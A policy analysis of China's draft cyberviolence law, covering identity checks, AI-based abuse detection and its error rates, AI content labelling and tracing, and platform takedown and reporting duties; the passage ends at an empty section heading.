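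The law also made websites hold identity data, which attracted hackers. In 2011 hackers stole user records from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. YouTube avoided the rule by switching off uploads and comments for users in South Korea, according to ETNews. In August 2012 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court found that the law undermined free speech, because people kept quiet for fear of punishment. The court also thought the rule served little public interest once much of the conversation had moved to social networks and mobile messaging, according to Cho and Kwon.

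The ruling stopped most websites from collecting identity numbers, but mobile providers still required them, as Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013) noted.

### Showing users' locations in China

China has also tried making part of a user's identity public. On 28 April 2022 Weibo began using internet addresses to show each user's province, or country if they were abroad, next to every post and comment. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses comments on 165 government and media accounts, which the researchers were already recording about every five minutes when the change came. This let them compare behaviour just before and after it, and capture many comments before censors could delete them.

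Officials had hoped to discourage misinformation and foreign interference, but overseas users did not withdraw, and their comments on international topics briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. Domestic users' comments on posts about a particular province fell from 8.21 to 0.42 per post, mostly because people from other provinces stopped commenting. Critical comments became less common, while replies insulting people for where they came from rose sharply.

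Yang and Xu attribute the silence mainly to those insults rather than to fear of the state. People in the province under discussion had more reason to fear local officials, yet they resumed commenting sooner. The study covers only prominent accounts and a short period, and Weibo displayed locations, not names. Even so, it is a warning for any policy that reveals information about users to each other, because the labels gave abusers something new to attack. Articles 12 and 13 avoid this problem by keeping users' identities hidden from other users.

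### The case for and against identity checks

Identity checks could help even if they don't make people more polite, because police and courts can't easily punish an abuser they can't identify. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, accepts in *Anonymity and identity shielding* that anonymity makes it harder to hold people responsible. Article 12 adds little here, because China's existing rules already tie most accounts to a phone number and its owner. The second check could add more, since it may reveal that the registered owner is not the person posting.

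Anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong, including whistleblowers and victims hiding from a violent partner. Human Rights Watch argues that real-name registration lets the Chinese authorities identify online commentators, which infringes their privacy and discourages them from speaking. The draft makes this objection more serious because, under its broad definition, a platform could treat a surge in criticism of officials as a risk and ask some of the critics to prove who they are. Even users the platform can already identify might then stop posting.

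The possible benefit is also limited because many people are willing to abuse others under their own names. In Cho and Kim's study, almost 5% of posts on the newspaper forum contained swear words, even though it displayed real names throughout. This was a higher share than on the forum with nicknames after the law took effect. China's real-name duty was already in force when strangers attacked Liu Xuezhou and Zheng Linghua. Re-verifying users only when their accounts show signs of being rented, stolen or mass-produced, and not when a discussion becomes heated, would keep most of the value of re-verification and subject fewer ordinary critics to it.

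## Detecting abuse and slowing its spread

The identity checks in Article 13 would start only after a platform has found a risk of cyberviolence. The article's first paragraph covers how platforms would look for such risks, and the second covers what they would have to do when they find one. MLex's *China's draft cyberbullying law imposes sweeping duties on platforms* (2026) pointed out that platforms would have to detect abuse and issue early warnings as well as remove posts.

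### What platforms would have to build

The first paragraph of Article 13 would require every platform to have a database of cyberviolence features, a library of typical cases and an early-warning model. Platforms would also have to combine AI and big-data tools with human review. The draft defines none of these items and leaves the details to other state rules. A "feature" is probably any measurable sign of abuse, such as a slur, a burst of posts from new accounts or one sentence repeated hundreds of times. The case library would hold past examples, which engineers could use to train and test detectors. The early-warning model would estimate whether a dispute is about to turn into an attack.

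The categories would come from the official classification standards under Article 15, which each platform would adapt to its own service. For example, a video app might need a rule on edits of someone's face that mock them. These rules would shape detection because engineers train detectors to reproduce the labels people gave earlier examples. If the standards define "provoking antagonism" broadly, the software will flag more criticism.

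Many companies already run moderation software, but it may not meet the new duties on monitoring and tracing. Kenneth Zhou, a partner at the law firm JunHe, wrote for Conventus Law that multinationals would need to check their existing systems against those duties.

### What happens when a platform finds a risk

The platform would first have to stop its algorithm from recommending the content. It would also have to warn users about risky behaviour, limit traffic, add a prominent risk label urging people to stay civil, and pause updates, which probably means temporarily stopping an account from posting. For example, if a video of a woman arguing on a train began attracting abuse, the platform would stop recommending the video, label it and restrict the accounts driving the attack.

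The measures in Article 13 require only a risk of cyberviolence, whereas deletion under Article 16 requires the platform to have found cyberviolence information. A lawful post could therefore lose most of its audience. The lower threshold makes sense for victims, because a platform that waits for proof will usually act too late, and lifting a traffic limit is easier than recovering from an attack. But a post about a current scandal loses much of its value if people see it a week later. Article 13 sets no maximum length for these measures and does not require platforms to lift them once the risk has passed.

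If views, searches, comments or complaints about the content rise significantly, the platform must also report promptly to "relevant departments". The article gives no figure for a significant rise, no deadline and no list of departments. Early reports could help the police protect someone in danger. They would also alert officials to public anger over events such as a factory accident or a corruption scandal, which produce the same rise in searches and comments.

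There is some evidence that warnings work. When Twitter asked people to reconsider hostile posts before publishing them, they deleted 9% and revised 22%, according to *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, a survey of research by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026). Most of the posts apparently went out unchanged, and the prompts raised concerns about discouraging legitimate criticism.

### How detectors work

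The oldest method compares each comment with a list of banned words. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) explains that if the list contains 傻瓜 ("fool"), the software blocks any comment containing it. This is fast and takes little computing power, but users soon replace the banned word with a homophone, a metaphor or a code name.

Newer detectors use language models. Engineers take a model that has already processed large amounts of text and train it further on thousands of comments that people have marked as abusive or harmless. The trained model gives each new comment a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it acts. With large chatbot-style models, engineers can skip the extra training and describe the task instead, perhaps with a few examples. These models are better at recognising sarcasm and veiled insults,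 but they cost more to run.

A pile-on is harder to detect than a single insult because much of the evidence lies outside any one post. GMT8 Press' *Douyin launches AI anti-cyberbullying initiative* (2026) gives the example of a comment section filling with the question "Has it been seven days?" This probably alludes to the seventh day after a death, an important date in Chinese mourning. One such comment could be innocent, so to recognise an attack, the software must detect that many people are posting the phrase to the same person and that it has a second meaning.

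Huang and colleagues divide early warning into four steps: collecting signals, combining them, estimating the risk and choosing a response. How fast hostility rises is a more reliable signal than its level at any one moment. Other signs include a sudden influx of accounts, unusual patterns of reposting and a shift towards addressing the target as "you". But there is little data at the start of a sudden attack, and waiting for more improves the estimate while leaving the victim exposed for longer. One study in the survey found that 64% of toxic exchanges became detectable within 24 hours of the first sign of trouble, but a victim can receive thousands of messages in that time.

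In an earlier Chinese study, *基于语义不一致性的网络暴力舆情预警方法*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for abnormal shifts in the meaning of Weibo posts from July to September 2022. Their method gave warnings of online abuse up to 36 hours ahead, with an accuracy of 76.57% and coverage of 60.92%. If coverage means the share of incidents that set off a warning, the method missed about four in ten.

Sustained abuse by a few people may not produce a surge. In August 2025 an obstetrician in Henan died after falling from a hospital building, and patients' relatives were suspected of having abused her online for a long time. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, found that 15 accounts linked to three medical disputes had posted 89 videos, according to China Daily's *Short-video sharing platform Douyin vows to crack down on cyberbullying* (2025). A system that detects sudden spikes could easily miss 89 videos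 spread over months. It would also have difficulty distinguishing abuse from a family's genuine complaint about medical care.

### Test results on Chinese-language abuse

Public Chinese data on whole incidents became available only recently. Of the 21 cyberbullying datasets that Huang and colleagues compared, 16 were in English and about two-thirds consisted of isolated posts or comments.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SCCD*, released the first public Chinese dataset organised by session, meaning a post together with its comments. It contains 677 Weibo sessions and 38,999 comments. They classed 52.3% of the sessions as cyberbullying, and within those sessions 39% of comments were abusive. They then tested several detectors on single comments and on whole sessions:

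| Detector | What it judged | Share of flags that were right | Share of abuse it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's commercial text filter | Comments | 62.3% | 21.9% |
| COLDetector, a research model | Comments | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on this dataset | Comments | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on this dataset | Sessions | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sessions | 91.4% | 89.0% |

Baidu's filter missed almost four in five abusive comments. The detectors often failed on implicit abuse, such as a joke that people from Henan cannot walk past a manhole cover, which relies on the stereotype that they are thieves. Missing context probably caused other errors. Given only the original post and its five most-liked comments, GPT-4o found 89% of the abusive sessions, compared with 64.5% without any comments. Context clearly helps, although a language model produced most of the comment labels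 and people checked only some of them.

Zhu, Zou and Wu (2025), in *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection*, built a larger dataset of 415,463 comments on 195 events from Douyin, Weibo, Xiaohongshu and Bilibili. They classed 86 of the events as cyberbullying incidents. The best detector, DeepSeek-V3 with five worked examples, classified 81.5% of test comments correctly. A program that flagged nothing would have been right almost as often across the whole dataset, where 80.8% of comments were harmless.

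The three annotators also disagreed about what counted as abuse, even though they had a written definition and long experience of Chinese social media. Their agreement score was 0.609, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and one pair scored only 0.436. The standards under Article 15 would therefore need to be quite detailed for platforms to apply them consistently.

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a numerical test for a concentrated attack, which Article 2 lacks. An event may count as an incident if the abusive comments in one time interval exceed 5% of all comments so far. It does count if abusive comments make up more than half the total in several intervals, with the threshold set at five. They then forecast the number of abusive comments in the next hour from the previous five hours of data. The best model had an average error of about 1.2 comments, but a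 measure that gives more weight to large errors came to 2.5, so some forecasts were much further off, possibly during the sudden peaks that matter most.

Identifying what makes a post hateful is harder still for detectors. STATE-ToxiCN, described in *AEGIS* (2026), is a set of 8,029 Chinese posts, 61.55% of which contain hate. Software tested on it must extract the target, the statement about the target and the group under attack, and judge whether the statement is hateful. The method that Li Wenyu, Zhang Xue and Chen Yufeng present in *面向中文细粒度仇恨识别的两阶段多轮问答框架* beat earlier leading methods but had an average score of just 38.85 out of 100. A platform that relied on such software might correctly flag a post but give its author the wrong reason.

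### Why most flags could be wrong

These tests contain a much higher share of abuse than ordinary traffic does, which makes detectors look more reliable than they would be in daily use. Suppose a platform checks 10 million posts, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are abusive. A detector that finds 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts would catch 9,000 abusive posts but also flag 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

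The 1% false-alarm rate in this example is optimistic. Yang and colleagues' published scores imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred were abusive, instead of about half, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 91% to about 9%. Newer models should make fewer errors, and harmless posts about cooking are easier to judge than the heated discussions in the dataset. But a detector still needs an extremely low false-alarm rate when abuse is rare.

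Human reviewers could remove many of the false flags, but checking them takes time. In a trial by Zhu and colleagues, one person judged about 120 comments an hour unaided and 360 with a machine-written explanation beside each comment. Reviewing 108,900 flags would therefore take about 900 hours unaided or 300 hours with explanations. However, reviewers in a hurry may accept the explanation without judging the comment themselves. Judging a pile-on would take longer, because the reviewer has to read the whole thread.

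A second automated check would leave fewer flagged posts to review. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 8,100 abusive posts and 999 harmless ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. Two real detectors would often misclassify the same slang, so the gain would be smaller. Huang and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement in which small models screen everything, large models check difficult cases, and people decide the most ambiguous or dangerous ones.

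Cost is another reason for this approach. The most thorough method that Zhu and colleagues timed took 3.47 seconds per comment on a $3,500 graphics card. Checking 10 million comments a day that way would require about 400 cards.

Article 13 requires human review but does not specify which decisions a person must make. Software could reasonably send prompts to stay civil without human review, because a mistaken one does little harm. Wrongly restricting a whole topic or suspending an account does more damage, so a person should confirm these measures, at least soon after they take effect in an emergency.

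### What Chinese platforms already do

Large platforms already do much of what Article 13 describes. Douyin's rules of March 2026 use three tests for cyberviolence: whether the conduct targets a specific person, whether it is harmful, and whether it is, or is likely to become, large-scale, repeated or sustained. Reviewers also consider the type of event, the number of participants, how often they post, how long the abuse lasts and how many complaints arrive, according to Huanqiu's *抖音发布2026网暴治理新规,判定更透明、治理更精准* (2026). One principle of the rules is to protect reasonable expression and public scrutiny. The rules are narrower than the draft, covering attacks on individuals but not organisations.

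In June 2026 Douyin added an AI agent that works with its detection models and staff. The company reported identifying 91.5% more potential risks each day and telephoning 147% more high-risk victims, according to GMT8 Press. Thousands of users a day turned on protective settings after a warning. Douyin also checks posts more often and more strictly as their audience grows, according to ganhuoku.cn (2025). This should catch some false flags and missed abuse before a post reaches millions of people.

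Toutiao, a news app from the same parent company, sent more than 3 million risk alerts in 2025 and acted on 360 million comments linked to cyberviolence, according to 36Kr's *今日头条发布2025年治理白皮书*. That is nearly a million comments a day, too many for people to review individually. Douyin reported that views of improper speech fell 63% in 2024, according to Huanqiu's *抖音发布2024治理报告* (2025).

These figures show a lot of activity but not how accurate it was. A 91.5% rise in identified risks could mean Douyin is finding more victims, raising more false alarms, or both. Article 21 would require the largest platforms to assess cyberviolence risks regularly and publish annual reports on their work. Those reports would be much more useful if they included error rates and the share of appeals that succeed.

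### The case for technical governance and its limits

Wang Ran, a law scholar at Tianjin University, gave the main argument for this kind of system in *论网络暴力的平台技术治理* (2024). She argued that lawsuits deal with one case at a time and that the CAC's regulation of content could not effectively prevent or control cyberviolence either. Platforms control the channels through which abuse spreads and hold the data needed to recognise it early, so Wang wanted them to build models for identifying abusive content and high-risk accounts. She also suggested trying social bots that post constructive messages to counter the abuse, provided that platforms controlled what the bots posted and how far those posts spread.

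The argument for early action is convincing, since a court cannot stop a pile-on within an hour. But Wang also wanted strict limits. She wanted detectors to consider the victim's feelings, the relationship between the people involved and the context, not only the words. Under what she called "technological due process", users would have rights to notice, information and an explanation of the algorithm's decision. Restrictions would have to be proportionate, and only large and very large platforms would have these duties.

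The draft adopts more of the technical measures she proposes than of the limits she would place on them. Article 13 applies to platforms of every size, so even a small hobby forum would need a feature database and an early-warning model. Article 22 requires platforms to give reasons and allow an appeal when they restrict or suspend an account over cyberviolence, but it does not mention explaining how an algorithm reached the decision. It also may not cover a post that the platform has stopped recommending, so its author might never learn why it lost readers. Extending notice and appeal to these limits on reach would fix this, and engineers could use successful appeals to find errors in their detectors.

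## Tracing and reporting abuse made with AI

The last paragraph of Article 13 adds duties on AI to the draft's requirements that platforms detect abuse and slow its spread. Platforms would have to do more to stop people using AI to make, copy, publish or spread cyberviolence information. They would also have to apply China's existing rules on AI content labels and get better at tracing content to the account, service or tool it came from. A platform that found a risk of AI abuse would have to take "corresponding measures", trace the information and report to "relevant departments".

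A risk is enough to trigger these duties, so they begin before anyone has established a violation. Du's English account left out the word "risk", which makes it seem that platforms need to act only once someone has used AI for abuse. The *Beijing News* kept the word in its Chinese summary. It matters most for reporting, because platforms have to report a risk from ordinary content only once public attention rises significantly. The AI paragraph has no such condition, so a platform might have to report a suspicious video that ten people had watched.

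The stricter rule makes some sense because one person with a chatbot can produce hundreds of differently worded insults in minutes, and a platform that waits for a surge loses time. But many people swap faces in videos for fun, and a platform that fears penalties may report many videos made as jokes.

Article 31(4), the matching ban on users, prohibits organisations and individuals from carrying out cyberviolence with AI technology such as content generation or "personalised pushing" (selecting posts for each user according to their interests). Most users don't control a platform's recommendation software, so the part about personalised pushing probably concerns companies, and people who manipulate or pay for recommendations.

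If personalised pushing also counts as AI under Article 13, an insult written by a person but recommended by an algorithm is arguably abuse "spread" with AI. Almost everything on an app like Douyin reaches users through such recommendations, so the article's stricter reporting rule could apply to nearly all abuse there. A more sensible reading is that the rule applies only when someone deliberately used AI for the attack, but this is not explicit in the draft.

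### How China labels AI content

The labelling duty in Article 13 refers to existing rules. The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling Measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. In its published answers about the Measures, the CAC said they are meant to show which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from.

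DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a translation of an earlier CAC draft, shows that regulators planned for tracing early on. The draft would have required companies offering face-swapping and similar services to mark the content produced and keep logs, so that the companies could later recognise and trace it. The final Deep Synthesis Provisions have applied since 10 January 2023, and the 2025 Measures add detail to their labelling rules.

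Under the national standard, the visible label for viewers of a video must contain both "AI" (or its Chinese equivalent) and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must appear at the edge or corner of the opening picture for at least two seconds. Its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for a video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

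Hidden labels are for companies and investigators. The app that makes a picture, audio clip or video writes a record into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. The record includes the name or code of the company that generated the content and that company's unique number for it. It also has fields for the platform that distributes the file and the platform's own number for it. None of these fields names the user, so an investigator has to ask the company which account the content number belongs to.

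The Measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are signals embedded in the picture or sound itself. The CAC said that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. This leaves a large gap in tracing cyberviolence, much of which consists of short comments. An insult copied from a chatbot into a comment box has no hidden label to trace.

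When a user uploads a file, the platform has to check its metadata. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English translation, sets out three outcomes, and the standard gives each a code:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label identifying the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
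| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In all three cases the platform also adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. If it finds nothing, it adds no notice. These labels concern only how someone made the content. A birthday greeting and a humiliating fake can both receive code 1, so the platform has to judge separately whether a post is abusive.

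Users can legally obtain copies without a visible label, but the company must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement, and must keep logs for at least six months, including who received the copy. Anyone who then publishes the content must declare that AI made it and label it. The Measures also prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and offering tools to do so.

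### A face-swapped video, step by step

Suppose someone uses a phone app to swap a 20-year-old student's face into a video of a drunk woman screaming at a waiter. They post the video on a different company's platform, where 400 accounts repost it with insults and the name of the student's university.

The first duty falls on the app company, which must put a hidden label in the file and a visible one on the video, because the standard lists visible labels for uses including face replacement. The app store should already have checked the company's labelling documents before offering the app. The 2022 draft also required face-editing services to remind users to get separate consent from the person whose face they were editing, though a reminder is unlikely to stop someone who wants to humiliate that person.

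The uploader must declare that AI made the video, and the platform must check the file whether or not he does. If the hidden label is intact, the platform adds a notice that the video is AI-generated. The notice helps the student a little, since viewers learn that she may never have screamed at anyone, but they can still mock her.

The platform then has to assess the risk of abuse. A single upload may not be cyberviolence under Article 2, but a realistic fake of a private person with insulting comments underneath should be enough to show a risk. The platform would have to slow the video's spread and re-verify any abnormal accounts. Under Article 16, it would also have to take down the reposts once it found them to be cyberviolence information.

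Tracing involves two searches. To find out who spread the video, the platform can use its own records, which show when each of the 400 accounts posted and may reveal that one person ran many of them. The hidden label adds little to this search. To find out who made the video, the platform would look for the earliest copy and read its label to identify the app. It would then need the app company to match the content number to an account.

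Article 13 does not require the app company to answer requests from another private company. The Measures direct companies to share more label information to help fight illegal activity, but they do not mention handing over a user's identity. Personal data law also restricts such disclosures, so the platform would probably report the app's name and the content number to the authorities, and the police would ask the app company for the account. Kenneth Zhou's note for Conventus Law cites Article 25, which requires network service providers to promptly help authorities that are inspecting them or collecting evidence.

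The search can fail at several points:

- The hidden label may be missing, because metadata is separate from the picture and some ordinary copying and conversion removes it. An excerpt may also leave out the opening seconds with the visible label.
- The label may be false. The standard provides a field for a digital signature, which could reveal tampering, but companies may leave it empty. An unsigned label is a useful lead and weak proof.
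- The person who made the video may not be the one who posted it. He might have sent it to a friend as a joke, and the app's records would lead to him and not to the friend.
- The logs may be gone. The Measures set a six-month minimum for copies supplied without visible labels, and a victim may come forward later than that.

The standard also allows only one hidden label per file, with one field for the distributing platform. If the video moves to a third platform, that platform's name will probably replace the second's. The label could then identify the app and the latest platform, but not any platforms in between.

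### Evidence on AI abuse, labels and detectors

Criminals in China were already using face-swapping before the labelling rules took effect. In September 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that criminals in several regions had taken victims' selfies from social media, made fake indecent photographs and used them for blackmail, according to Conventus Law. The CAC's note to its 2022 draft described people using similar technology to damage reputations and impersonate others for fraud. PYMNTS reported that by April 2026 the regulator was drafting rules on digital humans in response to concerns about large-scale face-swapping and voice cloning.

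These accounts are good evidence that the harm exists, but they do not measure how common it is. They also do not fully fit the draft's definition. A blackmailer who sends a fake photograph to one woman and threatens to publish it has committed a crime under existing law, but Article 2 would cover his conduct only if the threats were sustained or fell under the catch-all clause. The AI paragraph would be more useful once he posted the picture and others spread it.

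The labelling system works best when a person uses a mainstream Chinese app and shares the file directly. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, said the rules cover the whole chain of production, distribution and use. But labelling at the production stage depends on one company marking the file, and people often edit a video with several tools. If one app swaps the face, another clones the voice and a third adds captions, the standard permits only one hidden label and does not specify which of the three companies it should name.

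*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) found a similar problem with the European Union's AI Act, which also requires labels that both people and machines can read. The paper argues that companies cannot comply simply by labeling content after it is made. In its example of automated fact-checking, editors revise AI text repeatedly and the model can give different answers to the same request, so tracking where each part came from becomes infeasible. A face-swapped video is simpler than a text with many revisions, but repeated editing makes both harder to trace.

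When the label is missing and the user declares nothing, the platform has to rely on software that looks for traces of AI. The Measures set no minimum accuracy for this software and do not require companies to publish how often hidden labels survive an upload. Judging how much tracing Article 13 could achieve would require knowing both the software's accuracy and the labels' survival rate. The CAC could measure both by sending sample files through the main apps and platforms.

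Even fairly good detectors would miss many cases, because the platform has to recognise both the abuse and the use of AI. Suppose one detector finds 80% of abusive videos and another finds 80% of AI-made videos. If their errors are independent, the platform would recognise both in 64 of every 100 abusive AI videos. It might still remove some of the others as ordinary abuse, but it would not start the AI tracing procedure for them.

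If a student films a teacher hitting a classmate and the platform wrongly labels the video as suspected AI, viewers may dismiss it. The Measures provide no procedure for challenging a wrong label. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article, lists the lack of remedies among the Measures' defects, along with overlapping responsibilities and inconsistent compliance standards. It calls for clear principles on handling wrong labels. Article 22 of the draft provides a right of appeal but does not mention labels, so it is unclear whether it would help.

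The same law article warns against giving labelling duties too much weight in lawsuits over AI content. That caution makes sense here, because a missing label may show that a company broke the labelling rules but does not prove that the company caused the attack. Labelling the video correctly also does not excuse the person who made it.

### Do AI companies count as network service providers?

Article 13 applies to "network service providers", a term the first 40 articles do not define. Many of these providers' duties, such as stopping transmission, limiting traffic and letting users block strangers, suit companies that carry users' posts. The term would almost certainly cover a face-swapping app with a public video feed. It is less clear whether it covers an app that only makes videos, a chatbot, or a company that sells other businesses access to its model.

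Other Chinese rules address this question directly. The labelling standard defines a generation service provider as anyone who uses AI to offer generation services to the public, including through a programming interface for other software. The 2022 deep-synthesis draft included organisations providing technical support, and the 2026 draft on digital humans distinguishes between service providers, technical supporters and users. The cyberviolence draft could have used one of these definitions. Zhou's note treats the draft as relevant to multinational AI platforms, so companies may prepare for the broader reading.

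That reading would be useful because the company that runs the face-swapping app receives the student's photograph and the request before anyone posts the result, so it could refuse the request. The company also holds the record linking the video to an account, and a duty to cooperate would help the platform that finds the abuse trace it to that account.

The drawback is that companies would monitor material people never publish. Article 13 covers using AI to "make" cyberviolence information, so a chatbot company might have to trace and report a user who writes a cruel message in anger and then deletes it. Yet Article 2 requires conduct against someone through a network, and a deleted draft has harmed nobody. A separate rule for AI companies could require them to label content, keep limited records and refuse plainly abusive requests, and to report private drafts only if someone appeared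 to be in danger.

### How far tracing must go

The draft requires platforms to trace information but does not specify how far they must go. A platform could stop at the account that first posted a video, continue to the app that made it, or try to identify the person who used the app. The draft also sets no deadline or standard of reasonable effort. A small forum might find the first account within minutes, but it has no power to make a foreign app company open its records.

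The duty to improve tracing appears in the paragraph on AI, but the Chinese text refers to tracing cyberviolence information generally, so the same systems would presumably also work on posts written without AI. The Next Web's *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (2026) notes that critics object to such tools much as they do to real-name checks, because both show the authorities who is saying what.

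The low threshold could affect political satire. If someone makes an AI video of a mayor bathing in money and thousands of people share it, a platform could see a risk of cyberviolence against the mayor. It would then have to trace and report the video, even though no court or regulator had found it unlawful. The duty to give reasons in Article 22 would not help the video's creator if the platform had only traced and reported them.

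Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that evidence disappears quickly, so a late search does little for the victim. Separating preservation from disclosure would address much of this concern. At the risk stage, the platform could save the file, its label and the posting records. It would disclose the creator's identity only after finding probable cyberviolence, or earlier if someone faced immediate danger.

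### Foreign and downloadable models

The Deep Synthesis Provisions cover services provided within China. A foreign app that does not serve the Chinese market may never add a Chinese label, and its operator may ignore a Chinese platform's questions. The app may use a different kind of hidden label. The Measures define hidden labels broadly enough to include other formats, but the national standard specifies its own metadata field, and a platform's software may check only that field.

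Abuse made with downloadable models is even harder to trace. A person can run one on their own computer, where no company sees the request, checks an identity or keeps a log. The software might not add a label. Anyone who posts the result on a Chinese platform must still declare that it was made with AI, and the platform must look for traces of AI. But if the user doesn't declare it, the file can usually be traced only to the account that first posted it.

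This limits what the AI paragraph can do against careful abusers. It could still help when someone makes a cruel video on impulse in a popular app, since that person is less likely to have hidden the source. In other cases, identifying the first uploader and the accounts behind a coordinated attack will probably matter more than identifying the model. The draft could make this workable by requiring platforms to trace content as far as their own records and any readable label allow, and leaving further tracing to the police.

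## Removing posts, keeping records and reporting to the authorities

Article 16 of the draft requires a platform that finds cyberviolence information to stop transmitting it immediately, act against the posts or accounts involved, save the relevant records and report to the CAC and other departments.

### The sequence in Article 16

Suppose a customer posts a video of a quarrel with a delivery rider, and 300 accounts respond with insults and the rider's phone number. Once the platform finds that these posts are cyberviolence information, it must stop spreading them. It can also delete or block posts, disable links, limit what an account can do or earn, or close the account. The article does not tie these measures to the seriousness of the conduct, so a platform could delete one user's insult and close another's account over a similar one.

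The draft does not define "immediately" in hours, and the duty to act begins only when the platform "finds" the information. A platform that needs half a day to read a heated thread could argue that it had not yet found anything, while a regulator could reply that the first complaint counted as finding it.

The reporting duty in Article 16 applies even without a surge in attention, unlike the duty for ordinary content in Article 13. Read literally, it would require the platform to report all 300 posts. Large platforms act on far too many comments for that to be practical, so officials would probably want summaries, or only the serious cases. Platforms have to collect users' real identities, but the draft does not specify whether a report must name them. This matters a great deal if the target is a mayor and the "insults" include criticism, because a report could then identify the mayor's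 critics to the authorities.

Douyin preserves evidence of suspected crimes and passes it to the authorities, according to Legal Daily's *抖音持续治理涉未成年人不良内容，近一个月处置违规内容20.1万条* (2026). In one case, a complaint led the company to someone who had befriended children and tricked them into sending intimate pictures. Douyin closed the account and handed over its leads, and the police detained the suspect.

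### Blacklists and bans on new accounts

Article 16 requires platforms to take further measures, such as blacklisting and a ban on registering again, against accounts that organise or incite the posting of cyberviolence information or exploit cyberviolence for marketing.

Deleting posts is often not enough to stop abuse. Xinmin Weekly reported in 2023 that the wife of an influencer known as Guanguan had complained to a platform that screen recordings infringed likeness rights. The platform deleted the videos, but new accounts posted more. In September 2025, Douyin users attacked Cui Lili, who was in a legal dispute with the company that had dismissed her after her boss sexually assaulted her. As soon as Douyin's staff had dealt with one wave of complaints, new attacks appeared elsewhere, according to China Newsweek.

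The ban on re-registration would only partly solve this problem, because it does not cover people who only join in the abuse. Someone who loses an account for posting insults could open another the next day. For the people it does cover, the draft sets no time limit and provides no way to get off the blacklist.

Douyin is more forgiving towards accounts that break its rules on malicious marketing, such as those that mass-produce fake or provocative content. It penalised 3.874 million of them in about a year, while 2.32 million accounts recovered points by studying the rules or taking tests, according to ITHome's *抖音：开展“恶意营销号”治理，累计处置违规账号387.4万个* (2026). A similar scheme would suit a student who once urged friends to insult a classmate, but a company that stirs up abuse for traffic would probably take the test and carry on.

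### Saving the evidence

Because deleting a post can destroy the proof that it existed, Article 17 requires a platform that finds or deals with cyberviolence information to promptly save the content and data such as view, comment and repost counts. It also requires a tool that lets victims collect evidence themselves.

Under a 2013 judicial interpretation, a defamatory post counts as serious enough for criminal punishment if it gets 5,000 views or 500 reposts. Once the platform has deleted the post, a victim usually can't prove those figures without the platform's records.

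Article 17 sets no minimum or maximum period for keeping the data. A platform could delete it after a month, before the delivery rider had found a lawyer. Keeping it indefinitely would create a new risk of leaks, because the saved files would include the rider's phone number and everything else the attackers published. A fixed period that platforms extended during a complaint or lawsuit would reduce both problems.

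### Correcting rumours

Under Article 19, a platform that finds false or misleading content in cyberviolence information must promptly correct it, keep records and report to the authorities. In Zheng Linghua's case, a platform could have contacted her to check the invented story about her photographs and published a correction within hours.

An accusation of harassment against a manager is much harder to handle. If hundreds of people repeat it in abusive posts, the platform may have to act on the insults, but it usually cannot know whether the accusation is true. An official-looking correction could make an honest complainant look like a liar. Article 19 has no category for claims that remain in dispute, and "misleading" is broad enough to include a true account that leaves something out.

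Article 27 has government departments publish the facts when false or misleading content spreads widely and does great social harm. These departments often have the best information, but sometimes a department would have to correct a rumour about itself.

Douyin announced a related programme in September 2026, with an AI fact-checking page and regular notices about false stories, according to DoNews. Users can look up claims they doubt on the page, but they have less reason to check claims they already believe. Article 19 does not require platforms to send a correction to everyone who saw the original post.

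### Extra duties for the largest platforms

Article 21 covers platforms with a huge number of users or significant influence on users. They must set up a rapid-response mechanism for cyberviolence, assess the risks regularly, publish an annual report and accept public oversight. The draft does not define "huge" or specify who decides which platforms qualify.

China already has a numerical test that the CAC could borrow. The Network Data Security Regulation, in force since January 2025, sets its threshold for large platforms at 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users, as the lawyer Kenneth Zhou noted for Conventus Law. A user threshold would not cover every case, because "significant influence" could also describe a smaller service, such as a fan forum where most of a celebrity's followers gather.

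Zhou compared Article 21 with the rules for "very large online platforms" in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The two are similar in outline, but the DSA is much more specific:

| | Article 21 of the draft | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Platforms with a "huge" number of users or significant influence | Platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them |
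| Risk assessment | Regular, on cyberviolence | At least yearly, on several kinds of risk, including risks to free expression |
| Public report | Yearly, with no list of required contents | Every six months, including error rates for automated moderation |
| Outside checks | "Public oversight" | Yearly independent audits, and access to data for approved researchers |

The most important difference is in the risk assessment. A European platform must consider whether its own moderation harms free expression. The assessment under Article 21 covers only cyberviolence, so a platform that deleted every angry comment about a factory accident could report a very low risk.

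### Inspections and foreign companies

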